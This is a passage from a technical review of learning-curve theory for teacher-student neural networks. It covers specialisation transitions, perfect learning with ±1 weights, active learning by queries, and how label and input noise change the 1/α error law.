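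Most runs started from the teacher's own weights, which makes it easier for the student to finish near the teacher. When the 8-8-4 student started from random weights instead, the slope was practically the same, at 56, but the loss was higher because training got stuck in worse local minima. The test supports the predicted slope near a minimum, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds the best minimum.

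## How much data does the student need before the law begins?

The 1/α law applies when the student is close to its teacher. A student with several hidden units gets that close only after the units have specialised, and until then its error can plateau, with extra data barely lowering it. In networks much narrower than their input, the length of the plateau depends strongly on the activation function when training is very noisy. With little or no noise, it depends more on whether the algorithm can find the specialised state.

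### Why the error stalls

Suppose the teacher's K weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. Each hidden unit's output has a linear part and a nonlinear remainder, and the K linear parts add up to one weighted sum of the inputs. Only N numbers determine that sum, so the student can learn it from a number of examples proportional to N. The nonlinear remainders depend on the individual weight vectors, which together contain NK numbers.

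With few examples, all the student's units therefore do the same job. Each one leans slightly towards the sum of the teacher's weight vectors and supplies an equal share of the linear part. Biehl and colleagues calculated how this happens in a wide network of error-function units at high temperature. The overlaps of one student unit with all K teacher units add up to

$$\frac{x}{x+\pi}, \qquad x=\frac{\beta P}{N}.$$

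This total is 0.5 at x = π and 0.91 at x = 10π for any number of hidden units. When it is close to 1, the student has learned nearly all of the linear part, and each student unit has an overlap of about 1/K with every teacher unit.

The error then stalls at the variance of the nonlinear part, which is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.0150 for the error function and 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 for ReLU. Half of this error comes from the teacher's nonlinear output, which the student can't yet predict, and half from the student's own nonlinear output, which is almost unrelated to the teacher's. The student has already removed most of its initial error by then, because the linear part dominates the output.

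### How the transition follows from the free energy

Let S be a student unit's overlap with any teacher unit other than its own, and let Δ = R − S. On the plateau Δ is zero, and specialisation means that it becomes positive. For many hidden units at high temperature, the free energy per weight (multiplied by β) reduces to

$$\beta f(\Delta)=\alpha\beta\,\varepsilon(\Delta)-\tfrac12\ln(1-\Delta^2), \qquad \varepsilon(\Delta)=\sum_{k\ge2}c_k^2\,(1-\Delta^k),$$

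where cₖ is again the activation function's k-th Hermite coefficient. The sum starts at k = 2 because the student has already learned the linear part. The k-th components of a student unit and its teacher unit have a correlation of Δᵏ, so the higher components help only once Δ is fairly large.

For small Δ, the free energy is

$$\beta f \approx \text{constant}+\left(\tfrac12-\alpha\beta c_2^2\right)\Delta^2-\alpha\beta c_3^2\,\Delta^3+\left(\tfrac14-\alpha\beta c_4^2\right)\Delta^4.$$

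The ½ and ¼ come from the entropy, which favours unspecialised students, and the αβ terms come from the training error, which favours specialised ones.

For ReLU, c₂² = 1/(4π) and c₃ = 0. The coefficient of Δ² changes sign at αβ = 2π, where Δ = 0 stops being a minimum. Beyond it, Δ grows continuously from zero, with Δ² ≈ 3(αβ − 2π)/(5π), and the error falls continuously from its plateau of 0.091, with a kink at the transition. Oostwal and colleagues, who found this transition, showed that its position hardly depends on the number of hidden units, being about 6.1 for 2 units and 6.2 for 10.

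The error function is odd, so c₂ = 0 and the coefficient of Δ² stays at ½ however much data there is. The unspecialised state therefore remains a local minimum. The cubic term eventually creates another minimum well away from it. This specialised state appears at αβ = 60.99, with Δ ≈ 0.60, and becomes the stable state at 69.09, where Δ ≈ 0.76 and the error is 0.0089 instead of 0.0150.

The table gives the values of αβ for error-function networks of different widths, from Biehl and colleagues.

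| Hidden units | Specialised state appears | Specialised state becomes stable | Unspecialised state disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Many | 60.99 | 69.09 | 4πK |

In a very wide network, no number of examples proportional to NK reaches 4πK, so the poor state with error 0.0150 persists. Oostwal and colleagues found that in narrower networks with three or more units, another poor state replaces the unspecialised one at the last of these values and persists for any amount of data. In this state, each student unit overlaps less with its own teacher unit than with the others.

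A student in a poor state has to cross a free-energy barrier to leave it. At αβ = 69.09, the barrier between the two minima of a wide network is about 0.028 per weight. With 10,000 weights, a student is about 10¹²¹ times less likely to be at the top of the barrier than at the bottom, so random fluctuations will practically never carry it across.

Once the student specialises, the 1/α law sets in quickly. At high temperature, the error of a wide ReLU network is 14% above 1/(2αβ) at the transition and 10% above it at αβ = 15. With the error function as the activation, the error is 23% above it at αβ = 69.09.

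For a network with 1,000 inputs, 10 hidden units and β = 0.2, the high-temperature formulas for many units predict that specialisation begins at about 314,000 examples with ReLU. With the error function, they predict that the specialised state becomes the stable one at about 3.5 million examples, but that the unspecialised state persists until 6.3 million.

### What makes the transition sudden

Richert and colleagues showed that convexity doesn't explain the difference between ReLU, which is convex, and the error function, which isn't. They tested GELU, which isn't convex but specialises continuously like ReLU. For a slope parameter of γ = 1, its transition is at αβ ≈ 5.58, slightly earlier than for ReLU.

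They then mixed GELU with the error function. Even a small share of the error function made the transition discontinuous.

The cubic term in the free energy explains both findings. GELU and ReLU are each the sum of x/2 and an even function, so their cubic Hermite coefficient c₃ is zero. Adding any amount of the error function makes c₃ nonzero. At the value of αβ where the coefficient of Δ² vanishes, the negative cubic term already gives some positive Δ a lower free energy than Δ = 0, so the student must have jumped at a smaller αβ. Differentiating this free energy gives the same dependence on the mixing share that Richert and colleagues report.

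Networks with two hidden units are an exception. Swapping the two student units turns Δ into −Δ without changing the output, so the free energy can't contain odd powers of Δ. The transition is then continuous even for the error function.

When the transition is continuous, it occurs at αβ = 1/(2c₂²), so its position depends only on the quadratic component. For GELU, this value is lowest at γ = √2, at about 5.3. At γ = 0.1, where the function is almost linear, it is about 160.

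ReLU networks also have a competing state with Δ below zero, but it does much less harm. The reason is the identity

$$\max(0,y)=\max(0,-y)+y.$$

A student unit pointing the opposite way from its teacher unit produces the first term on the right. If all the student's units also lean slightly towards the sum of the teacher's vectors, they supply the missing linear terms. Oostwal and colleagues found that this reversed state has nearly the same error as the correct one in large networks, and exactly the same error in the limit of many units. A wide ReLU student can therefore follow the 1/α law even when all its units point the opposite way from their teacher units.

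### Lower temperatures

At high temperature, the generalisation error depends only on the product αβ. The replica calculations treat α and β separately, so they give the number of examples per weight that a less noisy student needs.

For wide ReLU networks, the replica calculation by Afanah and Rosenow gives a continuous transition at every temperature, at

$$\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}=2\pi\,(T+\varepsilon_0),$$

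where ε₀ ≈ 0.091 is the error on the plateau. The second form has a simple interpretation. The part of the teacher that the student can't yet reproduce acts like label noise, which adds to the training temperature just as it did for the linear student. At β = 10 the critical value is 1.20 examples per weight, and as the temperature goes to zero it falls to 0.57. A network with 10,000 weights would begin to specialise at 12,000 and 5,700 examples respectively.

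For the error function, Ahr and colleagues found a sudden transition at every temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, the transition moves down to α = 1, where the student jumps straight to zero error. The unspecialised state remains locally stable throughout.

Ahr and colleagues also found that, in the unspecialised state, students trained independently on the same examples begin to resemble one another once there is enough data, although their units still don't match the teacher's. This change happens at α ≈ 489 for β = 5, 139 for β = 10 and 6.18 for β = 100. It leaves the generalisation error at 0.0150 but raises the training error, which approaches 0.0150 as more data arrive. So with plenty of data, a student stuck in this state is easy to recognise from its training error.

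Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call such a state memorisation, and in their model it changes how ReLU networks specialise. At β = 10 they also find a continuous transition, but as the temperature goes to zero they find a discontinuous one, from memorisation to specialisation.

The two ReLU results don't necessarily conflict, because the two models have different rules for the length of the weight vectors. Afanah and Rosenow fix it at the teacher's value, so at zero temperature their student is a random pick from all students of that length that fit the examples. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues let the length vary and add a weight decay penalty of fixed strength. Their zero-temperature student is the one that best balances fit against small weights, and its length can differ from the teacher's. This setup favours memorisation when data are scarce.

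There is also a gap in the argument for a continuous transition at exactly zero temperature. Afanah and Rosenow expand the free energy for small overlaps, but one of the coefficients they rely on vanishes at the transition in this limit. Their full zero-temperature equations are more informative. They have a solution with

$$\alpha=\frac{2\pi\,\Delta\,\varepsilon(\Delta)}{(1-\Delta)\arcsin\Delta}.$$

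In the fixed-length model, Δ still grows continuously from zero at α = 0.57, but in proportion to the extra data instead of its square root. It reaches about 0.83 at α = 1, where the error is 0.032. A student with zero error then becomes the stable solution, so the error drops abruptly to zero.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues could test whether weight decay causes the disagreement by lowering the temperature while holding βλ at 1, as they already do for classification. Here β is the inverse temperature and λ is the strength of the decay. The weight-decay penalty would then match the distribution of the teacher's weights, which should keep the student's weight vectors at the right length. A continuous onset in this limit would suggest that weight decay is the cause.

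It would not settle everything, because both papers assume replica symmetry, meaning that any two students trained on the same data have the same typical overlap. Neither tests whether the solution is stable when this assumption is dropped. Ahr and colleagues note that for networks of threshold units, dropping it moved the transition inside the unspecialised state to a smaller α and made the transition continuous. Simulations could also help if they approached the transition from both sides in networks of increasing size. At a discontinuous transition, students that start near the teacher and students that start from random weights should end up with different errors over a range of α that doesn't shrink as the network grows.

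Weight decay also matters for shortening the plateau. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues mapped its effect for an error-function network with 10 hidden units and slightly noisy labels. Before specialisation is possible, strong decay is best because it prevents memorisation. Once there is enough data for specialisation, the best strength drops abruptly to a level that lets the units align with the teacher but still keeps the student from memorising. No single strength came close to the Bayes-optimal error at every α.

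### What training finds

In the earliest simulations, Biehl and colleagues ran Monte Carlo training on networks with only 50 inputs at β = 0.8, using 50,000 steps to settle and another 50,000 to record the overlaps. They tested error-function networks with two hidden units at αβ = 15 and 40, and with four hidden units at αβ = 30 and 60. For both network sizes, the overlaps showed no specialisation at the smaller value of αβ and clear specialisation at the larger one.

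Oostwal and colleagues trained students with 50 inputs and 4 hidden units at β = 1, and averaged over the last 1,000 steps of 20 runs. Each student started with a slight tilt towards one of the competing states. With ReLU units and 4,800 examples (α = 24), both the correct and the reversed state lasted until the end of the run, and their errors were similar. With error-function units, the gap in error between the competing states was much larger. These runs show that the states are long-lived, but not which one a student would reach from a random start or where the transition lies.

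The competing states also appeared when Ahr and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent at α = 5, with 150 inputs and 10 hidden units. Training paused on plateaus, and at small learning rates most of these belonged to either the specialised or the unspecialised state. At learning rates of about 2 and above, some errors were well above the predictions, and the students' hidden units became strongly correlated with one another.

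Pérez Ortiz and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much data is needed, training networks with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units on noiseless labels. In their runs with added noise (Langevin dynamics) at β = 10, networks that started near the teacher followed the specialised branch from the smallest α at which the theory allows it, but those that started from random weights followed it only at larger α.

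Ordinary gradient descent, started from random weights, reached the specialised branch at α ≈ 2.3 for ReLU and 2.5 for the error function. With 5,000 weights, that is about 11,500 and 12,500 examples. Below these values, its error was close to the prediction for memorisation.

| Training of a wide, narrow-compared-with-input network | Measure | ReLU | Error function |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature, specialised state becomes stable | αβ | 6.28 | 69.09 |
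| Zero temperature, fixed-length weights, specialised state becomes stable | α | 0.57 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from random weights reaches specialised branch | α | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The elevenfold difference between the activation functions at high temperature almost disappears with gradient descent. The Bayes-optimal error vanishes at α = 1, but both kinds of network need more than twice that much data. The extra data seems to be needed to find a good student, since the examples already contain enough information to identify the teacher.

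The values 2.3 and 2.5 are rough. Each curve comes from a single training set and one network size, so the experiments don't show how much the thresholds vary between training sets or whether they move as the network grows. Some low-temperature Langevin runs that started near the teacher had errors below the Bayes-optimal value, which is impossible for a large network in equilibrium. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the favourable start and to runs too short for its effect to disappear.

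### Teachers as wide as their input

All the transition points so far are for K much smaller than N. If K is comparable to N, a number of examples proportional to NK is also proportional to N², and that changes what a student can learn before it specialises.

The quadratic part of the teacher's output depends on its weight vectors only through an N × N matrix, which has about N²/2 independent entries. NK examples are far too few to estimate a general matrix of this kind when the network is narrow, but they can be enough when it is wide. The student can then learn the quadratic part as a whole without identifying any single hidden unit, which lowers the plateau. For ReLU, the plateau falls from 0.091 to 1/4 − 3/(4π) ≈ 0.011, the variance of the components beyond the quadratic one.

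*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* locates the specialisation transition for Bayes-optimal students in this regime by comparing two approximate free energies, one for students that specialise and one for students that don't. It places the transition where the better approximation switches from one to the other. This argument is heuristic. The paper measures data by P/N², so dividing its values by K/N gives examples per weight.

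Width makes little difference if the activation function has no quadratic component, because the student then has no quadratic part to learn early. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared their theory for narrow networks with one for wide networks and found that the Bayes-optimal curves for the error-function activation coincided at every α, including at the transition. The curves also coincided for a purely cubic activation.

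For ReLU networks with K = N, Afanah and Rosenow calculated in December 2025 that the student reaches the plateau of 0.011 at once and stays there however much data it receives. They also concluded that the error eventually falls as 1/(2αβ), whatever the width. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because a typical student's error can't both stay at 0.011 and fall as 1/(2αβ) when αβ is large.

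The conclusions come from different approximations. To find the plateau, Afanah and Rosenow expand the error for small overlaps and keep nothing beyond the squares, which removes the higher components. At K = N, only those components can drive specialisation, because the teacher's N perpendicular vectors span the whole input space and any student unit's squared overlaps with them add up to 1 whether or not it has specialised. To derive the 1/α law, they assume that each student unit is almost perfectly aligned with its teacher unit. They don't compare the free energies of the two states, so the calculation can't locate a transition between them.

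The expansion is also unreliable at this width because it drops the squared overlaps between different student units. It does so because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes each term small. But at K = N there are so many terms that, for random student vectors, they add 1/(8π) ≈ 0.040 to the error, more than three times the height of the plateau. A student would therefore need data to get down to 0.011, instead of starting there.

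Simulations of training support a plateau followed by specialisation. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, studied stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, with K and N growing in proportion. The student first learned the teacher's linear part, then its quadratic part, and stayed on a plateau until individual units began to align with the teacher's. Before this alignment, the overlaps between student and teacher units had a bell-shaped distribution, and two averages were enough to predict the error.

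The length of this plateau depends on r, the lowest degree above two in the activation function's Hermite expansion. It is 3 for the hyperbolic tangent and 4 for ReLU. Zhou and colleagues estimate that specialisation takes a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{K^r}{(\ln K)^{r-2}}$$

if the learning rate is as high as gradient noise allows. The network has NK weights, so apart from the logarithms, α at the onset grows in proportion to K for the hyperbolic tangent and to K² for ReLU. No fixed number of examples per weight is then enough for networks of every size.

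At a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the predicted number of examples is instead proportional to K^(1 + r/2), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Simulations with up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden units followed this prediction closely for r from 3 to 6. Under this rule, doubling both the inputs and the hidden units doubles the number of examples needed per weight in a ReLU network and multiplies it by about 1.4 in a hyperbolic tangent network.

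ReLU therefore loses the advantage it had in narrow networks at high temperature, where its quadratic component started specialisation. In a wide network, the student learns that component collectively, and specialisation begins only later, through the much weaker fourth-order component.

Zhou and colleagues argue that learning the linear and quadratic parts first keeps the student's weights close to those that reproduce these parts, which suppresses much of the gradient noise that would otherwise disturb the overlaps. This doesn't change the power of K, but for ReLU they estimate that it allows a learning rate about 75 times as high and shortens the plateau by the same factor.

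These estimates apply to training on a stream of fresh examples. Gradient descent on a fixed training set uses each example many times, and Zhou and colleagues cite work in which this reuse let two-layer networks learn directions that they learn only slowly in a single pass. The growth of α with width may therefore be specific to one-pass training.

Specialised units can also point in the wrong direction. In the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, some ReLU units aligned with their teacher units and others pointed the opposite way, because the even components of ReLU are the same for both directions. These students stopped improving before they matched the teacher perfectly. Hyperbolic tangent units, whose components are all odd, eventually aligned correctly.

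## When does the error reach zero or fall faster than 1/α?

The 1/α law requires that something, such as noise or labels that don't fully determine the weights, keeps the student from matching the teacher exactly. It also requires continuous weights, random training inputs and a teacher that is an isolated point in weight space. If any of these conditions fails, the error can reach zero or fall faster than 1/α.

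### Regression with exact labels

In regression without label noise, each label gives an exact equation for the teacher's weights. A linear teacher has N weights, so N random examples determine it. With αN examples, where α < 1, (1 − α)N directions in weight space remain undetermined. If all teachers of the same length were equally likely beforehand, the best guess for the teacher's component in each of these directions is zero, and the error is (1 − α)/2, which reaches zero at α = 1.

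The equations for a network with hidden units are nonlinear, so counting them proves nothing. But the replica calculation by Pérez Ortiz and colleagues gives the same threshold for wide networks, with a Bayes-optimal error of zero from α = 1. If the labels carry noise of variance σ², expanding their equations near full recovery gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma^2}{2(\alpha-1)}$$

for the Bayes-optimal prediction, measured against the teacher's noise-free output. This is the least-squares formula for a linear student, and it goes to zero with σ² at any α above 1.

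The result agrees with the 1/(2αβ) law, whose constant, T/2, goes to zero as β grows. For smooth regression, the law therefore describes only the effect of training temperature or label noise.

A student also needs a way to solve the equations. Gradient descent on a fixed training set needed more than two examples per weight to solve them in experiments by Pérez Ortiz and colleagues. One-pass gradient descent never solves the equations exactly, but its error can fall exponentially.

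The threshold can differ from 1. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved formulas for the optimal error of single units with random inputs in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. If only a fraction ρ of a linear teacher's weights are nonzero, and the student knows ρ but not which weights are nonzero, exact labels determine the teacher from α = ρ. The threshold is the same if each label gives only the absolute value of the weighted sum, but finding the teacher is then harder, and their algorithm needs α ≈ 1.128 even when every weight is nonzero (ρ = 1).

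A single ReLU unit with no zero weights needs α = 2 to reach zero error, because half its labels are zero and establish only that the weighted sum was not positive. In a wide ReLU network, nearly every label gives an equation for the weights, because the hidden units are rarely all off at once. With 10 hidden units and perpendicular teacher vectors, this happens for only about one input in 1,000.

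### Weights of plus or minus one

Suppose that the teacher and student are perceptrons whose N weights must each be +1 or −1. A student with one wrong weight has an overlap of 1 − 2/N with the teacher and an error of about 2/(π√N). For N = 1,000 this is about 2%, and no student has an error between 0 and that value, so the volume formula for continuous weights doesn't apply.

Haussler and colleagues replace the volume with a count. Let x be the fraction of wrong weights. About e^(NH(x)) students have this fraction, where

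$$H(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x).$$

Each has error ε(x) = arccos(1 − 2x)/π and fits αN random examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). The average number that fit is therefore about

$$\exp\Big\{N\big[H(x)+\alpha\ln\big(1-\varepsilon(x)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

Near the teacher, H(x) shrinks roughly as x ln(1/x), but the error shrinks only as √x, so the second term outweighs the first. Students with only a few wrong weights therefore disappear early. Students further away are so numerous that eliminating them takes more data. Once α exceeds 1.448, the expression in square brackets is negative for every positive x, and a large perceptron almost certainly has no wrong student left. The last students to disappear have about 15% of their weights wrong and an error of about 25%, so the bound on the error drops from about 25% straight to zero.

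The actual jump comes earlier, at an accepted value of α ≈ 1.245. Györgyi predicted the jump in 1990 with the replica method. The simple count puts it too late because rare training sets that many wrong students fit dominate the average. With 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, the average number of wrong students that fit is about 10²⁰, but none fit a typical training set. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the examples below the critical value, but only the teacher fits them above it.

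Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula behind this prediction and located the jump at 1.249. Solving their equations just below the jump gives an error of about 26% for a random surviving student and 19% for the majority vote. Haussler and colleagues also cite computer searches through all possible students with up to 32 weights, whose results are consistent with a jump at 1.245.

The optimal error can fall smoothly, without a jump, even when the teacher's weights are partly discrete. Barbier and colleagues found this for perceptron teachers with some weights exactly zero and the others Gaussian. The student's estimates of the nonzero weights can still be wrong by arbitrarily small amounts.

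At high training temperature, the jump to zero error follows from the free energy used earlier, with H(x) as the entropy. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* puts the jump at αβ = 1.69, where the typical error drops from about 30% to zero. The high-error state remains a local minimum of the free energy until αβ = 2.08, so a student can stay in it after the zero-error state has become more probable.

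### What efficient algorithms can find

Trying all 2ᴺ students takes too long when N is large. Barbier and colleagues compared the optimal error with that of generalised approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight. For the ±1 perceptron, the algorithm finds the teacher only above α ≈ 1.493.

| α | What changes for the ±1 perceptron |
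|---|---|
| 1 | Below this there are fewer yes-or-no labels than weights, so perfect learning is impossible |
| 1.245 | The teacher becomes the only student that fits |
| 1.448 | The simple count guarantees that no wrong student fits |
| 1.493 | Message passing finds the teacher |

When α is between 1.245 and 1.493, the examples identify the teacher, but Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for finding it and tended to think that none exists. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that find a student fitting all the examples, except possibly when α is between about 1.0 and 1.5. When α is below about 1.0, the student they find may differ from the teacher.

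The arrangement of the solutions may explain the difficulty. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, describe typical solutions as isolated, so moving between them requires changing a finite fraction of the weights. Efficient algorithms instead find solutions in rare, dense clusters, which break up as α grows. For some such problems, mathematicians have proved that gaps between solutions cause every algorithm to fail if its output changes little when the data change slightly. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) addresses a related problem without a teacher, in which ±1 weights must satisfy random constraints.

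The gap between the amount of data needed to learn the teacher in principle and the amount needed to learn it efficiently can be much wider. Benedetti and colleagues studied perceptrons whose output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. Making the alternation faster raises the amount of data that message passing needs without limit.

A simpler method works when data are plentiful. *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* considers a student that trains continuous weights and rounds them to the nearest allowed values. With yes-or-no labels, the rounded student's error falls faster than exponentially. A rounded ±1 weight is wrong only if the continuous weight differs from the teacher's by more than 1. If the typical deviation shrinks as 1/α and the deviations are Gaussian, the fraction of wrong weights falls roughly as e^(−cα²) for some constant c. For any finite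 N, the student eventually gets every weight right.

### Finite sets of rules

The count works for any finite set of rules. Haussler and colleagues compare it with a cruder bound that treats all wrong rules as equally hard to eliminate. For a ±1 perceptron with 1,000 weights, the cruder bound guarantees perfect learning after about 34,000 examples, while the count guarantees it after about 1,450.

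One of their examples is simple enough to work out completely. Each input is a list of N random bits, and each rule picks some of the bits and answers yes only if all of them are 1. Suppose that the teacher picks no bits and so always answers yes. A rule that picks i bits agrees with the teacher on a random input with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so every wrong rule has an error of at least ½. The average number of wrong rules that survive P examples is

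$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom Ni 2^{-iP}=(1+2^{-P})^N-1.$$

For N = 1,000 and P = 20, this is about 0.001, so 20 examples almost always leave only the teacher. The cruder bound assigns all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules the smallest possible error, ½, and needs about 1,010 examples for the same guarantee. Each example eliminates every rule that picks a bit whose value is 0. This rules out about half the remaining bits each time, so the number of examples needed is close to log₂N.

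The sudden drop disappears if the rules stay the same but the teacher always outputs no. A rule that uses i bits now has an error of 2⁻ⁱ, so some rules are almost perfect and hard to eliminate. The bound falls only as (ln α)/α, where α is the number of examples divided by log N. A finite set of rules therefore doesn't guarantee a sudden drop, which also depends on how many rules have small errors.

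### Examples chosen by the student

Random examples teach a perceptron less and less because the surviving students come to agree on nearly all inputs. If a fraction v of them answer +1 to a new input, learning its label is expected to reduce the logarithm of the version space's volume by

$$-v\ln v-(1-v)\ln(1-v).$$

*Learning from Minimum Entropy Queries in a Large Committee Machine* uses this quantity to choose inputs. It is largest for an even split, where the label supplies one bit of information. With a 99 to 1 split, the label supplies only 0.08 bits.

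If a student always queries inputs that split the version space evenly, each label halves the version space. After αN labels, its volume has shrunk by a factor of 2^(αN). Since the volume is proportional to εᴺ, the error falls as 2^(−α). With 1,000 weights, reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,300 more labels. With random examples, the best vote needs about 400,000 more labels for the same reduction.

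Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a practical version in 1992, called query by committee. It draws several students at random from the version space and queries the label of an input on which they disagree most. According to *QBDC* (2015), they found that the error is proportional to e^(−αI), where I is the information gained per query, and Freund and colleagues extended the result to more general problems in 1997.

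If the student has to search a stream of random inputs, it must examine a number proportional to 1/ε to find one that splits the committee. The total number examined over all searches also grows as 1/ε, so the error is still inversely proportional to the number of inputs examined, although it falls exponentially with the number labelled.

A fixed pool of inputs sets a limit for the same reason. Even with every input in the pool labelled, the best vote has an error of about 0.44 divided by the number of pool inputs per weight, so the exponential fall can't continue below that. Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019), in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, used the replica method to calculate how small the version space can get when a given number of inputs is chosen optimally from a pool. Message-passing algorithms that chose inputs by how uncertain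 their labels were came close to this optimum. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which may fail for the most extreme choices. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) proved precise error formulas for choosing from a pool, covering a broad class of convex training losses.

Choosing inputs also helps with ±1 weights. *Active online learning in the binary perceptron problem* (2019) shows that N + log₂N queries are enough to find all N weights. One method, for odd N, starts with an input of all +1s and considers switching its entries to −1 one after another. The teacher's weighted sum changes by 2 with each switch and ends with the opposite sign, so at some point it crosses between +1 and −1. A binary search finds that point in about log₂N queries. At the input there whose sum is +1, switching an entry changes the label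 only if the entry and its weight have the same sign, so each further query reveals one weight. With 1,001 weights, this method takes about 1,011 queries. Random examples take about 1,250 in principle and 1,490 with message passing.

These gains depend on the problem. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that exponential savings typically require simple rules, such as linear classifiers, and favourable label noise. In linear regression with noise, the uncertainty about the weights depends only on the inputs, so earlier answers don't help in choosing the next input. Covering all directions evenly lowers the least-squares error from σ²/(2(α − 1)) to σ²/(2α), but the error still falls as 1/α.

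### A whole region of perfect students

The last assumption is that the teacher is an isolated point. If the perfect students fill a region of positive volume, the annealed theory of Amari and colleagues predicts an error proportional to 1/t² after t examples. The threshold problem with no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 allows an exact check of this prediction.

We assume that the inputs are uniform over the rest of the range from 0 to 1 and that all thresholds between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand. Averaging exactly over the positions of the nearest inputs then gives the following errors at large t.

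| Student | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst threshold that fits | 1.5/t |
| Random threshold that fits | 8/t² |
| Midpoint of the thresholds that fit | 0.375 × 0.75ᵗ/t |

For the random student, the exact result is a 1/t² law that agrees with the annealed theory, even in the constant, because the total length of the surviving interval hardly varies between training sets. Other students follow different laws. The midpoint, which is also the majority vote, is wrong only if the nearest input on one side is much further from the gap than the nearest on the other, and this becomes exponentially unlikely as t grows. The worst student follows a 1/t law.

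The predictive entropy in this example also falls as 8/t², rather than as d/t, the rate in *A universal theorem on learning curves*. The d/t law requires the version space to shrink to a point, but here the version space shrinks to an interval of length 0.2.

The random student's 1/t² law extends to any fixed number of weights if the region has a smooth boundary and the error grows in proportion to distance from it. About 1/t of the surviving students then lie in a shell of thickness about 1/t around the region, each with an error of about 1/t, so the average error is about 1/t². The limit in which the numbers of weights and examples grow together seems to have no exact treatment.

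If a perceptron has only finitely many possible inputs, and none lies exactly on the teacher's boundary, then all students with weights close enough to the teacher's make no errors. Even for the worst student that fits the training examples, the error eventually falls exponentially, because an input with probability p remains unseen after t examples with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. With a million equally likely inputs, the exponential fall starts only after about a million examples.

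## What do noise, a fixed step size and an unreachable teacher do to the law?

Label noise sometimes leaves the 1/α law intact and sometimes makes the student approach the teacher more slowly, as 1/√α. Published rates also differ because papers measure different errors. With a fixed step size or a teacher that the student can't reproduce, the error stops falling at a positive value.

### Two ways to measure the error

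When labels are noisy, even the teacher mispredicts some of them. The ε used so far measures a student's disagreement with the clean teacher. The student's excess error is its error on new noisy labels minus that of the best possible student. In regression the two measures are equal, because independent noise of variance σ² adds σ²/2 to every student's error. For yes-or-no labels they can fall at different rates.

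Suppose that a random fraction f of a perceptron teacher's labels are flipped. Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima, in *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron*, give the student's error on new noisy labels as

$$f+(1-2f)\,\varepsilon.$$

The teacher's own error is f, so the excess error is (1 − 2f)ε. It falls at the same rate as the disagreement.

Now suppose instead that the noise enters before the teacher takes the sign. The label is the sign of y + sz, where z is a standard Gaussian variable and s is the strength of the noise. Noise on the inputs or on the teacher's weights has this effect. A student with overlap R then mispredicts a fraction arccos(R/√(1 + s²))/π of new labels. Near R = 1 its excess error is

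$$\frac{1-R}{\pi s}\approx\frac{\pi\varepsilon^2}{2s},$$

which is proportional to the square of the disagreement. For s = 1 the teacher itself mispredicts 25% of labels. A student that disagrees with the clean teacher on 10% of inputs mispredicts only about 1.5% more, and reducing the disagreement to 1% reduces this excess about a hundredfold. The two networks disagree only near the boundary, where the noise makes the labels almost random and the teacher does little better than the student.

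Uezu's *On the conditions for the existence of Perfect Learning and power law* covers both cases with one formula. If the average label scales as |y|^δ, where |y| is the distance from the boundary, the excess error is proportional to (1 − R)^((1+δ)/2), or equivalently to ε^(1+δ). The exponent δ is 0 for flipped labels and 1 for input noise.

### Flipped labels and noisy inputs

In *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, Schottky and Krey (1997) calculated both rates with the replica method, giving the random student and the Bayes-optimal vote the correct noise level.

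With flipped labels, the disagreement still falls as 1/α. Evaluating their formula for a perceptron gives the following constants.

| Labels flipped | Random student | Bayes-optimal vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625/α | 0.442/α |
| 1% | 0.70/α | 0.50/α |
| 10% | 1.30/α | 0.92/α |
| 20% | 2.54/α | 1.80/α |

Label flips don't change the exponent because they are equally likely at any distance from the boundary. Even very close to the boundary, more labels are right than wrong, so a handful of examples there can locate it as precisely as a single clean example would.

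With input noise, the disagreement falls only as 1/√α. For a perceptron with s = 1, it is 0.65/√α for the random student and 0.46/√α for the vote. The vote's excess error falls faster, as 0.33/α.

The slower rate agrees with the earlier estimate that examples from a strip of width w leave an angle of about √(w/α), since input noise keeps the useful strip from becoming narrower than s. For weak noise, Schottky and Krey's formula gives a disagreement of 0.53√(s/α) for the random student. This curve meets the noiseless one, 0.625/α, at α ≈ 1.4/s. With s = 0.01, about 0.3% of the labels are wrong, and the student follows the noiseless law until it has seen roughly 140 examples per weight.

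When data are scarce, flipping 10% of the labels has the same effect as discarding 36% of the examples, but weak input noise hardly matters. With plentiful data, the effect of the flipped labels rises to that of discarding 52% of the examples. Schottky and Krey found the same constants under flipped labels for networks with several hidden units, as long as each unit has its own inputs. Under input noise, the constant depends on the architecture.

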